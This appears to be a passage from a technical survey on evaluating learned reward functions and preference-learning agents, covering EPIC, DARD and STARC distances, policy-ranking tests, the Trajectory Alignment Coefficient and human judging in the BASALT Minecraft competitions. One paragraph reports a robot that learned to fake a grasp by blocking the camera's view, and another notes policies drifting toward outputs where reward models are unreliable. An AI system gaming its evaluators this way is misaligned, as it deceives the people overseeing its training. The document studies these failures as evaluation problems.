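Here $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The last term still pairs an $S'$ with an $S''$ that may not be reachable from it, though such moves are much closer to being possible than teleporting. The correlation step stays the same. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC did when the rewards were learned.

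Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), argue that DARD has no regret bound and that EPIC's bound wrongly measures the loss relative to the size of the reward. A heavily shaped reward can have very large values that cancel over an episode, so that the best and worst policies differ by only 1 point of return. A policy that loses that point is as bad as possible, yet the loss looks negligible relative to the reward's values.

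STARC also removes a second kind of harmless difference. Suppose pushing a door opens it or jams it with equal odds. Paying 10 if it opens and 0 if it jams gives the same average as paying 5 either way, so every policy keeps its expected return. EPIC can treat these rewards as different, but STARC doesn't. One of its recommended transformations is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big]$$

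where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under any fixed policy $\pi$, such as a random one. If $\pi$ is the optimal policy, this is the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues had shown that standard algorithms approximate that function, instead of the reward, when people judge clips by regret. STARC puts the advantage at distance zero from the reward it came from, as it should, even though their values can look completely different. A researcher can therefore use it to compare rewards learned from people with rewards learned from an oracle, without penalising people for labels that amount to shaping.

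After the transformation, STARC divides each reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also prove that there is a constant $U$ for which

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

whenever the second reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. $J_1$ is the expected return under the first reward. Suppose the first reward is the true goal and $U \cdot d$ is 0.1. Then any change of policy that the second reward counts as an improvement costs at most a tenth of the gap between the best and worst policies. This covers every pair of policies, including half-trained ones, whereas EPIC's original bound covers only the two optimal ones. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance is never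 a false alarm: some policy change that the second reward approves of really would lose a share of the range proportional to $d$.

The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't guarantee that $U$ is small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to interpret a version that runs from 0 to 1. A value near 0 means the two rewards rank policies in almost the same order, and a value near 1 means they rank them in almost the opposite order. Most pairs of rewards are unrelated and fall in between.

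Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, where they could compute the true regret. EPIC correlated with regret at 0.778, DARD at 0.782 and a comparable version of STARC at 0.856. On Reacher, they had to use samples to estimate the distance between the task reward and several hand-written rewards. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the task reward, which should have been at 0; 1.38 for an unrelated reward, which should have been at about 1.41; and 1.71 for the task reward with its sign reversed, which should have been at 2. The order is right, but a researcher who measured 0.90 for a single learned reward couldn't tell whether it was nearly equivalent to the task reward or only somewhat better than an unrelated one. Sampling remains a problem for all these distances, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition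 Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that contain few of the possible moves.

### The reference has to come from somewhere

EPIC, DARD and STARC all measure how far a learned reward is from a reference reward. On a benchmark, the obvious reference is the task reward, which can have faults of its own. Ant's task reward, for example, ranks a slow walker below a robot that stands still. A learned reward at distance zero from it has the same fault, and one that corrects the fault gets a worse score. Distance from the task reward therefore can't show whether a learned reward describes what people want.

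Measuring the distance between the learned reward and the task reward improves the test of recovery, in which the labels come from an oracle, because it helps distinguish causes of failure that return alone can't separate. If the two rewards are close and the policy is still poor, the problem is probably in the policy's training. If the distance is large, something went wrong earlier, in the choice of clips or the fitting of the reward.

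Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the true reward when it isn't available. The first is to train a reference reward on a very large set of human judgements and compare rewards learned from less data with it. If the reference lies within 0.05 of what people want, and a learned reward lies within 0.10 of the reference, then the learned reward lies within 0.15 of what people want. But nobody can measure the 0.05 without the true reward. The second is to learn several rewards by different methods and trust the largest group that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if all the methods learned from the same clips, since none of them would have information about anything the clips didn't show.

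Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2026, replace the reference reward with a ranked series of policies. They start from a set of comparisons and assume that all the preferred trajectories came from one expert policy and all the rejected ones from one weaker policy. Their method has four stages:

1. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
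2. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
3. Shift the imitating policy towards the better actions a little at a time, and save versions along the way. If two actions start out equally likely and their estimated values differ by 1, the better one's probability might go from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%.
4. Run the saved policies, add up the candidate reward each collects, and compare the order with the order in which they were made.

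In theory each saved policy is better than the one before, so a good reward should rank them in the same order. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders, averaged over starting states. With five policies, swapping the best two gives a score of 0.9, and reversing the whole order gives −1. The method never trains a policy on the candidate reward, so researchers can reuse the same saved policies to check any number of candidates.

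Wang and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah and on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent needs a key to open a door. They wrote rewards that were increasingly bad by design:

| Candidate reward | Score on HalfCheetah | Score on DoorKey |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Task reward with shaping | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| With a small bonus for a second goal | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| With a large bonus for a second goal | 0.52 | 0.48 |
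| Random or constant | −0.93 | −0.94 |

The scores are in the intended order on both tasks. STARC, which had the task reward as its reference, did worse here. On HalfCheetah, it estimated a larger distance from the task reward for the shaped copy (0.67) than for the version with the small bonus (0.25), although the shaped copy's true distance is zero.

The method needs no reference reward, but this experiment had one, because the "expert" was an agent trained on the task reward. The weaker policy was a checkpoint from the same training run, so no human preferences were involved. None of the five candidates was a learned reward. The assumption about experts also doesn't fit how most preference labels are collected. Early in training, a labeller might prefer one clip of a falling robot to another, but it would be a mistake to treat the preferred clip as expert behaviour. Wang and colleagues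 also caution that the second-stage estimates become unreliable with few comparisons, and that a high score supports the reward only for behaviour like that in the trajectories.

### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* takes the reference from a person. Someone ranks a set of behaviours, the reward ranks the same behaviours by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

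$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a person ranks the two behaviours in each of ten pairs. The reward agrees on seven, disagrees on two and gives equal returns in one. Then

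$$\sigma = \frac{7-2}{\sqrt{(7+2+1)(7+2+0)}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.53$$

Without the tied pair, it would be $5/9$, or 0.56, so a reward scores slightly lower when it fails to separate behaviours the person can tell apart.

Every pair counts equally, however serious the mistake. The driving reward that gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing ranks a driver who crashes on one trip in ten above a parked car. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* assumes a person would rather stay parked. The reward gets the other five of the six possible pairs right and scores 0.67, which looks respectable despite the seriousness of the mistake.

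The behaviours being ranked must start from the same state or the same mix of states. Otherwise potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policies, can change how the reward ranks the behaviours and therefore its score. This is a reason to rank whole episodes rather than short clips cut from the middle. Ranking episodes takes time, but a person may not need to rank many. On the Hungry-Thirsty grid task, rewards' scores on 12 episodes correlated highly with their scores on 1,200.

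The paper also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward. Eleven practitioners saw a ranking of 12 episodes of Hungry-Thirsty and then, over several rounds, picked the better of two rewards. When they saw only the rewards' values, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With the coefficient they succeeded 93% of the time. (The paper calls this a 41% increase, which is relative. The difference is 28 percentage points.)

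The study had only eleven participants, but each tried every condition, which makes the comparison stronger than if they had been split into groups. The researchers told participants that the ranking came from a domain expert, but they had computed it from the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger. They then used the same measure to decide which reward trained the better agents. The study therefore shows that the coefficient passes on the information in a ranking, but not whether an actual expert's ranking would have been good enough.

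Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used human judgements and gave participants a harder task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Eleven other practitioners saw 15 of the pairs and adjusted the eight weights of a reward to match those comparisons. Five could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, and the other six could also see the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

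The average success rate was 0.63 with the coefficient and 0.20 without it, which Muslimani and colleagues report as a statistically significant difference. The standard errors were 0.18 and 0.20. For the five people without the coefficient, a standard error of 0.20 is about as large as it can be with that average, so one participant's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four participants' rewards hardly at all. If one more person in that group had found good weights, the average would have been about 0.40. The result is encouraging because the coefficient contained no information that participants couldn't have counted from the returns on the screen, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

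Participants with the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also use a smooth version of it to train a learned reward automatically. For each pair, with $y = 1$ if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, it adds

$$y \cdot \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau^{(1)}) - G(\tau^{(2)}))\big)$$

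where $G$ is the return under the learned reward and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to small differences. This score can't go below −1 for any pair. If the learned reward is 20 points on the wrong side of a label, the usual cross-entropy loss for that pair is about 20, while the loss based on this formula never exceeds 2. One careless click therefore does less harm. On Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper, rewards trained this way did as well as those trained with cross-entropy, or better. Once a reward has been trained to raise the coefficient on a set of pairs, though, its coefficient on those pairs is no longer an independent check.

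When Wang and colleagues compared the coefficient with their own method, it was a perfect 1 for the task reward, the shaped copy and both versions with a second goal, so it didn't distinguish a good reward from a seriously flawed one. This happened because each pair contained an expert trajectory and one from a half-trained agent, and even a flawed reward can rank the expert's higher. The coefficient would probably have been more informative with pairs that people judge closer in quality, including some in which only one agent pursues the second goal.

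### Scoring the task reward itself

A distance takes the task reward as correct by definition. A person's rankings don't, so researchers can use them to score the benchmark's own reward. Some of the human labels described earlier already allow a rough calculation. The drone annotator agreed with the powerloop reward on 561 pairs, disagreed on 363 and called 76 equal, which gives

$$\sigma = \frac{561 - 363}{\sqrt{924 \times 1000}} \approx 0.21$$

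if the reward itself produced no ties. The same calculation gives about 0.2 for the backflip students and about 0.74 for Kompatscher and colleagues' participants.

These figures are rough because they come from short clips that started in different states, and a low value can still mean that the labeller made mistakes. But they put the task reward on the same scale as any other candidate. The natural next step is to ask people to rank a new set of whole episodes and compute the coefficient for both the learned reward and the task reward. If the learned reward scores clearly higher, it better describes what those people want, and a low task return for an agent trained on it would be a poor reason to reject it.

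None of these studies made that comparison. It would take little work, because it requires no new policies and perhaps only a dozen episodes, which people could rank without knowing anything about rewards. The episodes should include both agents that score well and agents that people like, since the two rewards are most likely to disagree on those.

### Accuracy on held-out preferences

The simplest check on a learned reward is to set aside some of the human labels before training and measure the fraction that the reward predicts correctly. When there are no ties, this accuracy is equivalent to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient $\sigma$, because $\sigma = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$. For example, an accuracy of 90% corresponds to a coefficient of 0.8.

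A learned reward's high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy. Skalse and colleagues explain that the accuracy applies to the behaviour in the test set, and a policy trained on the reward will behave differently. Suppose 1 clip in 100 shows a robot throwing itself forward and landing on its face. People hate this, but the learned reward rates it above everything else, while ranking all other clips correctly. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such clip, so the reward is 98% accurate. An agent trained on it will throw itself forward at every opportunity. If only 1 clip in 1,000 shows the fall, the accuracy rises to 99.8% and the trained agent is just as bad.

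(Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that this problem is general.)

A low enough error would rule out the fault. In the first version of the example, a reward that is wrong on fewer than 2% of pairs can't be rating the fall above everything else. In the second version, the error would have to be below 0.2%. The accuracy a researcher should demand therefore depends on how rare the worst behaviour is in the test set, but a researcher who knew that would already know which behaviour to check for.

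Accuracy on human labels can't show that a learned reward is nearly perfect, because people label inconsistently. If half of the pairs are so close that labellers choose at random, even a perfect reward will predict only 75% of the answers. A reward with 74% accuracy might then be almost perfect, or it might have a serious fault that affects a few pairs in a hundred. Low accuracy can also be harmless, because confusing two nearly identical clips has very little effect on the agent's performance.

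The errors also tend to occur among the outputs that the learned reward rates highly. McKinney and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues of a language model trained to be helpful and harmless. Its reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when it gave both answers a high score. A policy trained on that reward model learns to write high-scoring answers, so it moves towards the answers on which the reward model is least reliable. Average accuracy over all pairs hides this, so researchers could report accuracy separately for the pairs that the learned reward rates most highly.

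A test set would help if it contained behaviour like the trained policy's. Labels collected before training mostly don't cover that behaviour, because the policy hasn't produced it yet. Researchers can write unusual behaviour by hand, as Gleave and colleagues did with their false goal, or take it from agents trained on other rewards. They still have to train an agent on this particular reward to find out what it will do.

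## What is learned when people judge the finished behaviour?

The most direct test of a trained agent is to ask people who didn't supply the training labels to compare its behaviour with another agent's and say which did the job better. This test needs no reward function, so researchers can use it for the goals that preference learning is meant to serve. The crossed design for distinguishing labelling errors from differences in goals also depends on this test.

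Few studies have people judge the finished behaviour. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* surveys 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and reports that fewer than half tested their algorithms with participants other than the authors. Of the studies that did, 41% included non-experts, or at most nine of the 45.

People can also take part in a study without judging the finished behaviour. In the same paper's own experiment, 16 people supplied 40 or 48 preferences per run to train agents to swing a pendulum or a pole upright, but the researchers then scored the agents by the task reward. Scoring them this way does little harm here, because hardly anyone would dispute what success looks like.

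### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 used human judgement as the main score. Teams built agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, building a beautiful waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, penning two animals of the same kind beside a village house, and building a new house in the village's style without harming the village. Each task came with a short description in English and no reward function.

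*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the competition scored agents. For each match, the organisers chose two agents, a task and a test world, and showed one video of each agent to a contractor, who decided which agent had done the task better. It took thousands of these comparisons to reach a reasonably stable ranking.

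A rating system called TrueSkill turned the results into scores. It describes each agent's skill by a mean and a standard deviation. A win over a strong opponent raises the mean more than a win over a weak one, and the standard deviation shrinks as results come in. To combine the four tasks, the organisers converted each rating $x$ into

$$\frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

and averaged the results, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. The 1 in the denominator matters when every agent is about equally bad. Without it, dividing by a tiny $\sigma$ would turn trivial differences into large ones. In 2021, the agents' house-building scores ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18. The top four teams and the organisers' baseline, which imitated human players, scored as follows:

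| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Imitation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Without that task, its average would be −0.05, compared with 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. The judges compared entries within each task, but the organisers' choice of how to weight the tasks against each other determined the winner.

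The ranking was also noisy. TrueSkill's standard deviation for one agent on one task was typically around 0.7, so for the average over four tasks it is at most about 0.35. The first- and third-place scores differ by only 0.12. Shah and colleagues accept that a second round of judging might reorder the top three. They also point out that the scores only describe an agent relative to the others in the competition, so scores from different years are not comparable.

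Developing an agent was hard without a reward function, because teams couldn't easily tell whether a change had helped. The public leaderboard had too few comparisons to guide them, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. NotYourRL trained a reward model on automatically labelled clips, and the model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But training the agent with the reward model didn't visibly change the agent's behaviour, so the team left the model out.

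In 2022, the organisers added an introductory task, crafting a diamond shovel, that did have a reward function. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of the competition's demonstrations and judgements, keeps this task for quick experiments but requires human judges for the final evaluation.

### What the judging cost and what it revealed

Judging whole episodes is slow. *BEDD* contains 3,049 comparisons that took 273 hours, or about 5.4 minutes each, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of short clips. However, *BEDD*'s Minecraft judges also explained their choice in writing and answered several further questions. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the original proposal, estimated that judging would cost about $100 per submission and therefore planned to pay for it only at the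 end.

The 2022 judges were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who needed a strong record on the site and had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). The organisers still threw out 417 answers, 12% of the total, mostly by checking the written explanations for duplicates and irrelevant text. The remaining 3,049 answers came from 65 workers.

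These judges rated two human experts far above the agents, with average scores of 2.43 and 2.17. The best agent, GoUp, scored 0.73, the imitation baseline scored −0.32, and an agent that acted at random scored −1.35. GoUp combined hand-written scripts with networks that recognised caves, animals and flat ground. The organisers could allow this mixture because any method that did the task better counted as progress.

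Preference learning didn't do well. KAIROS entered again with an agent that learned partly from human comparisons and scored −0.36, and KABasalt, which aimed for a similar approach, scored −0.38. Both were slightly below the imitation baseline, though the difference is too small to mean much, and the human judgements gave no sign that the comparisons had helped. But these teams had taken on a harder engineering problem than the winners, and the competition's advisers gave them both research prizes.

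According to Milani and colleagues, answers to the additional questions showed that GoUp created waterfalls almost as reliably as the human players but did poorly at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. A single score would hide this difference, and a program that checked only for a waterfall would have rated GoUp close to human level.

### A robot judged by success and by people

BASALT had no task reward to compare with the judges' opinions. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) reports both a success rate and a human judgement for the same policies. The policies drive a simulated robot across open ground to a goal while avoiding obstacles.

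The researchers collected 350 comparisons between routes with the same start, goal and obstacles. The labeller also ticked reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The researchers fitted a learned reward to the choices and added it to the task reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. In some versions the reward network was also trained to predict the reasons, and in some a regularisation term kept the learned reward small and smooth over time.

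Three annotators then compared matched pairs of routes without knowing which policy had produced each route, and they could skip a pair. The subjective score is the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the policy's route. Success means reaching the goal without a collision.

| Weight of learned reward | Added to the choices | Success rate | Subjective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nothing | 66.7% | 33.1% |
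| | Reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| | Regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| | Both | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Nothing | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| | Reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| | Regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| | Both | 73.3% | 80.0% |

At a weight of 0.2, the four versions rank in the same order by success rate and by human judgement. At 0.1, only the top two change places, and their subjective scores differ by 1.1 points. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would have chosen the version people rated highest at 0.2 and one they rated almost as highly at 0.1.

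At a weight of 0.2, adding reasons raised the success rate by only 3.3 points but the subjective score by 43.5, so the annotators must have responded to something besides whether the robot arrived. One possibility is the distance it kept from obstacles, which increased from 1.78 to 2.01. However, regularisation alone pleased the annotators at least as much as the reasons did, which weakens the case for collecting reasons.

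The increase from 33.1% to 65.4% is several times the spread between the annotators, whose scores had standard deviations of 6.4 and 7.2 points. That spread doesn't measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained the policies again. Nayak and colleagues' account of the blind study also leaves out which policy each one was compared with, and whether the annotators had supplied the training labels, in which case they weren't independent judges of the result.

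### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose people prefer algorithm A to algorithm B in 26 of 40 comparisons, a win rate of 65%. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent comparisons is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{40}} \approx 0.15$$

The true win rate could therefore be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. Kim and colleagues' evaluation on AntMaze had 40 trials, so it could detect a large difference between two methods but not a modest one.

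Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 350 comparisons. At the pace of the Minecraft judges, that is 31 hours of work for one pair of algorithms.

Draws make win rates even less certain. In 2022, Milani and colleagues' judges called 44% of the animal-pen comparisons a draw. At that rate, only 22 of 40 comparisons produce a winner, and the margin of error around a 65% win rate grows to 20 points. The draw rate was 80% in 2021. The later agents were better and easier to tell apart, but the organisers also replaced contractors with crowd workers, which may account for some of the drop.

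A rating system reduces the number of comparisons needed by using every result to rate every agent. The 17 agents in *BEDD* form 136 pairs, and each task has about 760 comparisons, an average of fewer than six per pair. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the system can place A above C even with few direct comparisons between them. This assumes that a single scale of skill describes the agents.

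The formula for the margin also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If all 40 show the same two trained policies, they provide fairly good evidence about those policies but very little about the two algorithms, since another training run might produce a much better or worse policy. Judging a few episodes from each of ten training runs is usually better than judging many episodes from one. Using several judges is also usually better, because 40 answers from one person mostly reflect that person's taste.

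### What the judges can get wrong

People can only judge what they see. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned from human feedback to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

New judges watching through the same camera would not have solved the problem. An agent trained on human labels learns what looks good from the labellers' viewpoint, so an evaluation should change the viewpoint as well as the people. For grasping, an even better test is to check whether the object rises with the hand. A simple program can do that more reliably than a person with a poor view.

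BASALT's house-building task addressed visibility by requiring the agent to give the viewer a brief tour of the finished house, showing all the walls and the roof.

Judges may also have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of the answers people give when they rate language models aren't preferences. People sometimes have no opinion and answer because someone asked, or they form one on the spot and would have answered differently given a different wording or order. In data on harmful prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

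That figure may not apply to judgements of robot behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable when one option is clearly better. Most people will give the same answer if asked again whether a robot fell over, but they may be less consistent about which of two competent walks looks more natural.

Researchers can measure how often judges have no real preference by showing some pairs twice, with the left and right videos swapped and some time in between. If a judge has no preference on half of the pairs and picks at random each time, the two sets of answers will agree on 75% of pairs, made up of all the pairs with a real preference and half of the others. An overall win rate of 65% would then mean an 80% win rate on the pairs where the judge had a preference and 50% on the rest. Offering a draw, as BASALT did, lets people say they have no preference.

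Repeating questions won't reveal that two judges have understood the task differently. One might judge a "beautiful waterfall" by its size and another by the view, and both could answer consistently. BASALT's separate questions about location and picture quality help by showing which qualities the judges who preferred an agent had in mind.

Judges can also understand the task in the same way and still want different things. Suppose three people compare a fast robot, a steady one and a quiet one:

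| Judge | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Steady | Quiet |
| 2 | Steady | Quiet | Fast |
| 3 | Quiet | Fast | Steady |

The fast robot beats the steady one by two votes to one, the steady robot beats the quiet one, and the quiet robot beats the fast one. Every judge has a clear favourite, but a rating system would give all three robots about the same score, as if the judges had no preference. Publishing each judge's results separately would show their preferences.

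Disagreement also complicates the advice to use judges who didn't supply the labels. Kharyal and colleagues learned separate rewards for each of their eight participants, whose ratings differed widely. The researchers' new algorithm still earned a higher task return than an older one on both robots, so the differences between people didn't change which algorithm did better on that measure. But nobody asked the participants whether they liked the robots trained on their own ratings. An outsider might reject a robot that does exactly what its labeller wanted, so if the aim is to suit one person, that person has to be one of the judges.

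### Substitutes for human judges

Because human judging is expensive, researchers look for ways to get more information from recorded episodes. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) addresses the problem that success rates often can't separate two agents. Across several benchmarks, mostly of language-model agents, both agents succeeded or both failed on about 75% of task instances. Comparing the recorded episodes in more detail reduces such ties to about 35%.

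Despite the name, the preferences don't come from people. They come from a rule, that reaching the same level of progress sooner is better. Diaz gives several ways to apply it. Suppose two robot arms both finish a task, and the benchmark counts the first stage as 60% of the progress:

| | Reaches 60% | Finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Arm A | Step 10 | Step 60 |
| Arm B | Step 30 | Step 50 |

The two arms tie on success rate. Lexicographic Return compares them at the highest level of progress where they differ, so B wins because it finished first. Return-Paired Preference credits each stage to the arm that reached it first and weights it by its share of the progress, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Even after accepting that sooner is better, a researcher still has to decide whether finishing first matters more than reaching the earlier stages first, and the formula applies that decision to every episode.

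The method detects differences well. After a correction for multiple tests, 58.5% of pairs of models differed significantly in success rate, and 78.4% in Return-Paired Preference. Neither measure showed a difference when Diaz compared a model with itself. In small environments with a known best policy, Diaz also created a series of progressively worse agents by adding random actions. Success rate recovered only 12.8% of the correct rankings, while all the new measures recovered more than 94%.

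Those results show that the measures can detect how directly an agent reaches a goal, but not that people would agree with the ranking. A robot arm that slams a window open quickly would rank above one that opens it gently. Any flaw in the benchmark's record of progress would also affect the measures. Diaz says that the method depends on intermediate rewards reflecting real progress, and that speed isn't always desirable. The method is a good way to get more information from a task reward that researchers already trust.

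Vision-language models, which can interpret video as well as text, could also substitute for human judges. They could assess far more episodes than people can, and *ROOT* has already used three AI models to rate the posture and coordination of simulated robots. Milani and colleagues suggest using automated judges alongside human ones for quick feedback during development.

Researchers could test such a model on the recorded judgements in *BEDD* by showing it the same pairs of videos and counting how often it makes the same choice as the human judge. They should report the close pairs separately, because a model that can tell an expert player from a random agent might still be useless for ranking the two best algorithms. As with the gold reward models for language, the model used as the judge shouldn't be the one that supplied the training labels.
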